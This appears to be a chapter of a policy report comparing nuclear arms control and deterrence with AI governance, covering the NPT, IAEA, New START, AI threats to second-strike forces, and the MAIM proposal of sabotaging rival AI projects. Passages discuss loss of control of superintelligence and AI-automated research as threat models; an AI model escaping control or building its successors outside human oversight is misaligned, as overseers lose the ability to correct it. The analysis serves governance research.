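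The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN in June. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, it was so unattractive to Moscow because no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the Soviet Union had to let outsiders survey its resources before the United States gave up anything. Washington could have taken the information and then abandoned the plan. The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators.

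In December 1946, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was effectively a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed secrets that the Soviet Union considered vital to its survival. Baruch also spent months fighting over the veto, but the veto hardly mattered because the only real penalty for breaking the agreement was war, which no veto could prevent.

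### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles so that it would reach Washington sooner. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose teleprinters instead of telephones to reduce the chance of misunderstanding.

In the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft over the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged US ship, not to join the fighting. A hotline can clear up that kind of confusion, though nobody can show that the confusion would otherwise have led to war. A hotline also can't make the other side answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

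### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the treaty and gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country that has joined the treaty and then built a bomb.

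This record probably overstates the treaty's effect. Countries that wanted a bomb could stay out, so the members were already less likely to build one. Kennedy was also describing what might happen if governments failed to act, not predicting that it would.

Alliances partly explain why more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. Ankit Panda, in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists America's alliances among the things that have made nuclear weapons easier to live with. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which also depended on its protection, to end their weapons programs. Money also influenced some decisions. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, partly because a bomb would have taken funds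 from its conventional forces.

The treaty probably still helped, because a country is more willing to go without the bomb if it can check that its neighbors are doing the same. But nobody can say how much of the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the actual number of nuclear states is due to the treaty.

### The inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find. They look especially for missing amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

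Nuclear inspections work only for material that inspectors know about. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a research center that inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test for traces of secret work, but only in countries that accept it.

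In North Korea, the inspectors did catch the cheating. Their 1992 samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council, but years of pressure and negotiation did not stop the program. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better inspections would have helped in Iraq, but North Korea's program continued because no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing it to stop.

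### American and Russian arms treaties

*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of treaties with the large cuts in American and Russian stockpiles since the Cold War, but the timing supports only part of that claim. The first limits, agreed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile, and the world's total number of warheads kept growing until 1986. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, 2,692 in all, and let inspectors watch, but relations were already improving by then. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel promises, without a treaty or inspections.

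So better relations probably caused much of the reduction. The treaties added predictability, because each side could count the other's missiles instead of preparing for the worst. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Even so, a US report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found only that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Both countries apparently still preferred the limits to an arms race, although the US estimate was less certain without inspections.

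### Where things stand in late 2026

Before New START expired on February 5, 2026, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Washington never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to negotiate, arguing that the United States and Russia should cut their far larger arsenals first.

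On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms talks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient." The three countries, along with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022, and the five have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 with few results.

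The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. On May 22, 2026, their conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The main obstacle, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the line, while Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. Negotiators had already dropped a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

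The treaty still binds its 191 members, so the conference's failure to agree on a text changes no one's legal duties. The failure reflects the consensus rule as much as the state of the treaty. Even if each of the 130 countries attending had an independent 1% chance of blocking the text, the conference would fail 73% of the time (1 − 0.99^130). The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm, because they could persuade other governments that accepting inspectors does not protect them.

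### What would reduce the risk most?

Williams and colleagues asked their nuclear experts and superforecasters how much six policies would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and how likely governments were to adopt each one. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: chance of adoption |
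|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| US president loses sole launch authority | 10% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 6.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Treaty ending production of bomb material | 9% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| All six | 50% | — | 42% | — |

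The communications network would be a more secure version of the hotline, linking the leaders of all nine nuclear states. Supporters often cited the Cuban missile crisis. Doubters thought some leaders wouldn't answer, or would use the network to spread false information. A country can do a fail-safe review without anyone else's consent, but some participants objected that accidents are a small part of the risk.

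If the six policies worked independently, the experts' estimates would combine to a 65% reduction. Their estimate of 50% for all six together suggests they expect some overlap, since a hotline call and a better warning system might prevent the same mistaken launch.

The low chances of adoption matter more. A 15% chance of a 25% reduction gives an expected reduction of less than 4%. The experts thought that $500 million for a nonprofit campaigning for the network would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. They put the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people at 5%, so the campaign would lower that risk by 0.125 percentage points, at a cost of about $40,000 per life saved. On the superforecasters' figures, the cost is about $400,000. Multiplying medians is crude, but both figures are well below the several million dollars per life saved that US regulators routinely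 accept for safety rules.

### How similar is AI?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz examines 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it also helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Six features show where the differences matter.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does the nuclear lesson apply? |
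|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips from a few suppliers | Partly |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Poorly |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | A trained model is a set of files | No |
| Civilian value | Uncertain in the 1940s | Already large | Partly |
| Visible tests | Explosions that rivals can detect | No equivalent | No |
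| Shared fear of use | Widespread after Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree | Not yet |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, since they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But Panda points out that it is much harder to say how many chips are dangerous than how much uranium is, because data and training methods matter too. The laws of physics keep the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fairly stable. If better methods halved the compute needed for a dangerous model each year, a compute limit set today would be about a thousand times too high in ten years.

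**Developers.** Governments built the bomb and could decide among themselves to limit it. Companies lead AI development, and an international agreement wouldn't stop them unless national laws enforced it. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centers at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project. The companies spending this money have strong reasons to lobby against limits. But a government can give orders to a company in its own territory, which it can't do to a rival state.

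Someone who steals a trained AI model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium. Controls on chips therefore work best before a dangerous model exists and are much less effective once its files are public.

**Civilian value.** The NPT could offer reactors and medical isotopes to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. AI is valuable enough to support a similar bargain, and some of the works Hatz reviews propose sharing its benefits with countries that accept limits. However, a country could run a power station without having a bomb, while the same AI model may both write business software and find ways into a rival's networks. This makes it harder to share AI's benefits without also sharing its dangerous capabilities.

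**Visible tests.** American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, though President Truman seemed to doubt for years that the Soviets had the bomb. An AI breakthrough leaves no such traces. Before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, a rival government would have had no obvious way to tell that the companies' unreleased models could find them.

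Hiroshima gave countries a shared fear of nuclear weapons, but one study in Hatz's review argues that this was not enough. It argues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Citing the Baruch Plan, the same study warns that rivals will reject any arrangement that preserves one country's lead. China would have little reason to accept limits on its chips if American companies could carry on as before. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but neither government has described a limit it would accept.

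Zaidi and Dafoe give another reason restraint is harder with AI. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it loses little by accepting a limit on them. But AI has no obvious point at which further improvement stops being useful, so a country that believes its rival will keep gaining from AI has a much stronger reason to cheat on a limit.

### An IAEA for AI?

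In mid-2023, academics, companies, the UN secretary-general and others proposed an international agency for AI modeled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common objections to the idea. The first is that governments don't agree on the danger, and the paper replies that international summits and scientific reports can build agreement. The second is that software is harder to inspect than uranium, which the paper considers a difference of degree. The third is that the IAEA itself has failed, and the paper replies that it is a success by most assessments.

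The reply about the IAEA is the strongest. North Korea got the bomb, but the agency's inspectors had caught it lying. The reply about software is weaker, because the agency's main method is to account for a known quantity of material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent to that quantity, and that a new agency without one would copy the IAEA's form but lack the knowledge that makes it work. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 were also skeptical, and preferred to start with smaller steps, such as voluntary commitments and regular meetings between experts.

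Nuclear institutions also took a long time to build. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the first bomb, the hotline was set up after 18 years, and the NPT took effect after 25. The first treaty to reduce arsenals took 42 years. An AI treaty that took as long as the NPT would arrive in 2047, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a much faster proposal, in which the United States and China would begin negotiating immediately and set up an agency by 2028. Nothing in the nuclear record suggests that rivals can do this so quickly without a severe shock, and the Baruch Plan failed even after the shock of Hiroshima.

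The IAEA also does work that would be easier to copy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites its conventions on nuclear accidents, which require governments to warn one another and arrange help. Countries agreed on these in 1986, within months of the Chernobyl disaster. A similar agreement could require governments to report serious AI incidents, such as the breach of Hugging Face, without anyone having to count chips or give up a model. But it would depend heavily on honest reporting. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident, whereas an AI accident inside a laboratory may leave nothing for other countries to detect.

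## Can deterrence survive AI, and can it restrain AI?

States can also restrain one another through deterrence, without a treaty or inspectors. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI might take that ability away by helping an attacker find hidden weapons or shoot down the missiles that survive. Some strategists also want to apply deterrence to AI itself, with governments threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate everyone else.

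### Finding hidden weapons

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, they listed three ways a country could escape retaliation. It could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also cut the links that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched.

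The worry about a splendid first strike is older than today's AI. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that modern missiles were far more accurate than those of the Cold War. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) points out that accurate missiles can carry smaller warheads. He thinks an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would remove one reason leaders have never attempted one.

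Accuracy is enough against missile silos, which don't move. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive by hiding, and AI might help find them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how drones could watch launchers continuously while software combined data from many sources to track them almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages could detect submarines heading for the open ocean. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI is good at finding patterns in huge amounts of data.

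But the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. On land, an attacker who locates a launcher still has to pass on its position and hit it before it drives away. Countermeasures can be very cheap, such as netting over a road or a truck made to look like a launcher. Lalwani cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could improve deception enough to offset what it adds to detection. Geist also thinks some of these search problems may be too computationally hard for even extremely advanced AI to solve.

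The side hiding its weapons doesn't always keep up with the side searching for them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But it was never good enough for a disarming first strike. This suggests that one side can stay behind for two decades without losing its ability to retaliate, although the Soviet Union also had many land-based missiles.

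### Shooting down the rest

An attacker with good missile defenses would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few that survived. But missile defense has always cost more than offense. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale expects AI to change the economics of missile defense. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is always cheaper than adding the interceptors to stop them. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If an interceptor then cost $100,000 and the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the cost advantage.

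But that example needs the price to fall a hundredfold, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall. That would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, before counting any decoys the missile might carry. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult on his own figures. At the two rocket companies he examines, the direct cost of what they sell is 31% to 51% of spending, and that cost would remain even if AI did all their research and office work for free. Pimpale does expect production to get cheaper too, since it includes engineers' time and parts whose price is mostly research and testing. He also assumes that the country behind in AI gets no savings from it, which is doubtful because freely available models have recently trailed the best ones by only four to seven months in hacking skill.

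### How sure could an attacker be?

If a country has four submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all four 66% of the time (0.9^4). At least one survives the other 34% of the time, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. To be 99% sure of destroying all four, the attacker would need a 99.75% chance against each. If the country also had 100 mobile launchers, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each submarine and launcher to be 99% sure of destroying them all.

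Independence is a generous assumption, however, because submarines of the same class have the same hull, engines and routines, so a method that finds one may find them all. Suppose a new detection method has a 90% chance of working. If it works, the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, and if it doesn't, only a 9% chance. The attacker's overall chance of destroying any one submarine is still 90%, but the chance of destroying the whole fleet is much higher than if the losses were independent.

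| Outcome | Independent chances | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker destroys all four | 66% | 86% |
| At least one survives | 34% | 14% |
| All four survive | 0.01% | 7% |

A shared weakness cuts the 34% by more than half. It also makes a failed attack far worse for the attacker, who would usually face three or four surviving submarines instead of one. Nobody can find out in advance whether a fleet has such a weakness, because a country can't rehearse an attack on another's entire fleet. Countries with submarines, mobile launchers and silos have some protection, since one breakthrough is unlikely to expose all three, but Britain relies on submarines alone.

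Cutting the links to command might at least delay retaliation, and Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to do this. But British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also predicts that even quite speculative ways of disabling an arsenal would leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

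In a long-running dispute over whether an imperfect first strike would be worth anything, most academics think it wouldn't. An attack that destroyed 90% of Russia's stockpiled warheads would leave about 440, more than enough to ruin the United States. But the US government has long favored "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Russia and China know that better tracking would therefore matter a great deal to some American planners, even if destroying an entire arsenal in a first strike remained impossible.

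### Fear of a first strike

A country that fears for its weapons may behave dangerously even if they are perfectly safe. Suppose its warning system reports an attack. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, a loss of L. Waiting when the attack is real would mean losing weapons before they could be used, a loss of W. A leader who simply compares the two should launch only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds

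**L / (L + W)**

If the country's submarines are safe, W is small. If W is 1% of L, the leader should wait unless the alarm is more than 99% likely to be real. If the leader thinks that AI has exposed the submarines, W might rise to a quarter of L, which lowers the threshold to 80%. In the invented crisis described earlier, the alarm had a 91% chance of being real, so a leader who thought the submarines were safe would wait, while one who thought they were exposed would launch, whether or not anybody could actually find them.

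Horowitz expects the countries least sure they could retaliate to take the greatest risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He also thinks there tends to be a period when people believe a new technology works better than it does. During such a period, a government could overrate both its own AI and its enemy's.

Winter-Levy gives three examples of natural responses to this fear: driving mobile launchers faster, cutting back on radio messages and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. All three make an arsenal harder to destroy, but they also make an accident more likely. Pimpale expects governments to start changing their nuclear forces well before anyone completes the projects they fear.

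Sudden progress would make this worse. Winter-Levy argues that the danger depends on whether a country gains an advantage from AI faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice millions of new ocean sensors but might not notice software that helped a country learn much more from intelligence it already had. Because such software is hard to detect, a government can never be sure a rival lacks it.

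Horowitz notes that no real evidence yet settles the argument. Still, the optimists seem to have the better case that AI won't soon let anyone disarm Russia or the United States, because an attacker would have to solve several hard problems at once without testing the attack first. North Korea, with about 60 warheads, has more reason to worry. The optimists' arguments do much less to address the fear of being disarmed, which depends on what governments believe about secret programs.

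### The case against racing

Fear of losing an AI race could also lead to war directly. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if governments expect the first country with artificial general intelligence to dominate the others, they have a reason to attack before a rival builds it. The rival could promise not to abuse its power, but it would have no way to make the promise believable.

People who favor racing often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows a country's payoffs under that view, on an arbitrary scale.

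| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. *Against racing to AGI* lowers the score when both race from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and makes war more likely. That alone doesn't change the decision, since a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

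The decision does change if the 4 is too high. A country that races alone might lose control of its AI, be attacked by a frightened rival, or win and find that its nuclear-armed rivals still won't obey. If those risks reduce the 4 to 2, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how much the winner would gain, and the argument over submarines bears on that.

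### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to turn the temptation to attack a rival's AI into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four steps:

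1. A country with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals would see this coming and would sabotage the project rather than accept either outcome.
3. They could do so fairly easily, because the most advanced AI needs huge data centers that are hard to hide or protect.
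4. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing, so the result is a standoff.

The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

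Rivals would respond to a breach in stages. They would start with spying and covert disruption, and attack data centers openly only if those failed. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the stages clear beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a small step for the start of a war. They also propose building large data centers far from cities and discouraging countries from fortifying them. Their model is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses to keep both superpowers vulnerable.

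A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They add that the prospect of sabotage can deter a country even if it wouldn't know who was responsible. But a state following MAIM has to judge what its rival may soon be able to do, which is much easier to get wrong than whether warheads have landed.

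The argument works only if all four steps above are true. IAPS gives the first premise of its own version about a 70% probability, because China is likely to become more aware of AI's importance. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 24%.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions drawn from research on deterrence. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, though the essay gives only its author's view.

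| Condition | Does MAIM meet it, according to MIRI? |
|---|---|
| A rival can't take the unwanted step without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because any model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research |
| Others can monitor the line | Poorly, since even developers can't predict what their next model will do |
| They can communicate it clearly | Not yet, because the original proposal doesn't define it precisely |
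| They are able to carry out the threat | Partly, because sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it |
| They are willing to carry it out | Uncertain, because open attacks could lead to war, though starting small may help to show resolve |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Probably not, if the prize is world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because leaders might become cautious or panic |

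No row is a clear yes. Hendrycks and Khoja answered several similar criticisms, including those by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney and by a group at RAND, but their answers vary in quality.

### Judging a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments can't monitor one another's AI well enough. They can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than its US rivals. Research is also spread over many laboratories, which makes it harder to monitor. Spying to monitor a rival looks much the same as spying to steal its work, so monitoring could raise tensions.

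A government might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and sabotage the service by mistake. Suppose that in any quarter there is a 2% chance that a rival has secretly automated its AI research. Suppose also that intelligence agencies notice this 80% of the time, and wrongly report it in 10% of the quarters when it hasn't happened. Only 14% of their reports would then be correct. Over five years in which the rival never automated its research, they would have an 88% chance of making at least one false report.

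Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years, which would leave time to notice it. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but a policy of sabotaging rivals based on such reports would turn many false reports into attacks. Their best point is that the first response could be mild, so a mistake would do less harm.

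They also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a government needs inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed a line, and it can't make a believable threat about a line it can't monitor. The government could threaten something else, such as unrelated parts of the rival's economy, but that would be ordinary coercion with its usual risks.

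Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country could also approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

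This answer doesn't work well for AI research because automation, unlike a national blackout, is a matter of degree. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, so the company was well below the threshold in Hendrycks and Khoja's definition. But it is hard to say whether a rival should act at 50%, 80% or 95%. The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, based on ratings by its own models, and an outside government would have even less evidence.

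### Delay or denial

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains from success. MAIM relies mainly on denial through sabotage, but a sabotaged project can recover. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model or move the work to another site. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

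Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a sharper objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal. They argue that a country loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead with the program. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project, G the gain from winning the race, and K whatever sabotage costs the country beyond the project itself. The threat deters only if s × K is greater than (1 − s) × G, which means that

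**K > G × (1 − s) / s**

If K is zero, racing is worthwhile whenever sabotage might fail. If sabotage works 90% of the time, K must exceed a ninth of G to deter racing. If it works half the time, K must exceed G. Since Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as something close to world domination, unreliable sabotage would deter racing only if it came with a punishment on the scale of a major war.

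Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it continued anyway, other countries would learn something about its intentions. This is a good defense of a more modest claim. In the original paper, governments assume that rivals will disable their project before it is finished, whereas in the reply the threat of sabotage delays the project by some years.

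Extra years could still be valuable if people used them to make AI safer or to negotiate. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. The exercises were games with few players, and this outcome is far from a standoff, but it isn't obviously worse than an unrestricted race.

### Would sabotage start a war?

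A threat to attack a nuclear power's most valuable technology is credible only if the attacker is willing to risk nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target could deter such an attack. The 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination, which is uncertain and some way off, to an immediate risk of nuclear war.

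Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the country trying to dominate the world is the aggressor, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They think governments will agree once they understand what superintelligence means. Perhaps they will, but the country under attack would still decide how to respond, and it would probably see things differently. This argument also conflicts with their defense of vague red lines. If hints of nuclear retaliation have protected the American power grid from cyberattack, similar hints could protect American data centers from sabotage.

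The comparison with Iran has the same weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself mentions two closer precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States did neither, even though China did not yet have a bomb at the time.

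MAIM also depends on whether second-strike forces survive AI. If they do, the country that wins the race still can't dominate its nuclear-armed rivals, so those rivals have much less reason to risk a war by sabotaging it. If AI makes those forces vulnerable, sabotage is easier to justify, which makes the threat more believable but also more dangerous, because the country falling behind may be desperate enough to use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

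Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high if countries restrain one another through threats of sabotage, and as medium if governments leave AI companies largely alone. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium under threats of sabotage and high under light regulation. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favor a halt, which they rate as safer than either. Their ratings are judgments, but they fairly describe the trade-off under MAIM, which is a greater chance of war between nuclear powers in return for more time before anyone builds superintelligence.

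### What governments did in 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the leading AI powers. Events in 2026 partly tested that claim, because companies moved openly towards the proposed red line. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to what MAIM is supposed to prevent.

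No government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage OpenAI or any other company over this. The Shenzhen summit in November produced no limit on AI. In 2025, MIRI had already asked why no threats or sabotage were visible, apart from export controls on chips.

There are several possible explanations. Sabotage might be happening in secret. People still direct most AI research, so no country has crossed the line. In October, for example, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. China may also be close enough behind the United States not to panic. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM wrote that states have less reason to sabotage one another while the gap between them is small.

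All of these are consistent with MAIM, so the quiet is only weak evidence that governments would never act. It is better evidence against the claim that MAIM already exists, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Neither American nor Chinese companies have visibly slowed their research for fear of sabotage. Governments may not believe that superintelligence is near, or that it would be decisive. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype in the debate about military AI and uses MAIM as an example.

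### Protecting AI instead of threatening it

Some of MAIM's critics would rather reduce the reasons for attacking first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt. It attributes much of the danger to the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

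This puts them at odds with Hendrycks and colleagues over whether countries should protect their data centers. Both sides can appeal to nuclear history. Missile defenses made deterrence less stable because they might have let a country attack without suffering retaliation, while hiding missiles in submarines made it more stable because a country whose weapons could survive an attack had less reason to panic. Protecting data centers could have either effect. It makes a country that would use its AI to dominate others more likely to succeed, but it gives a country that mostly fears losing its AI to an enemy less reason to strike first.

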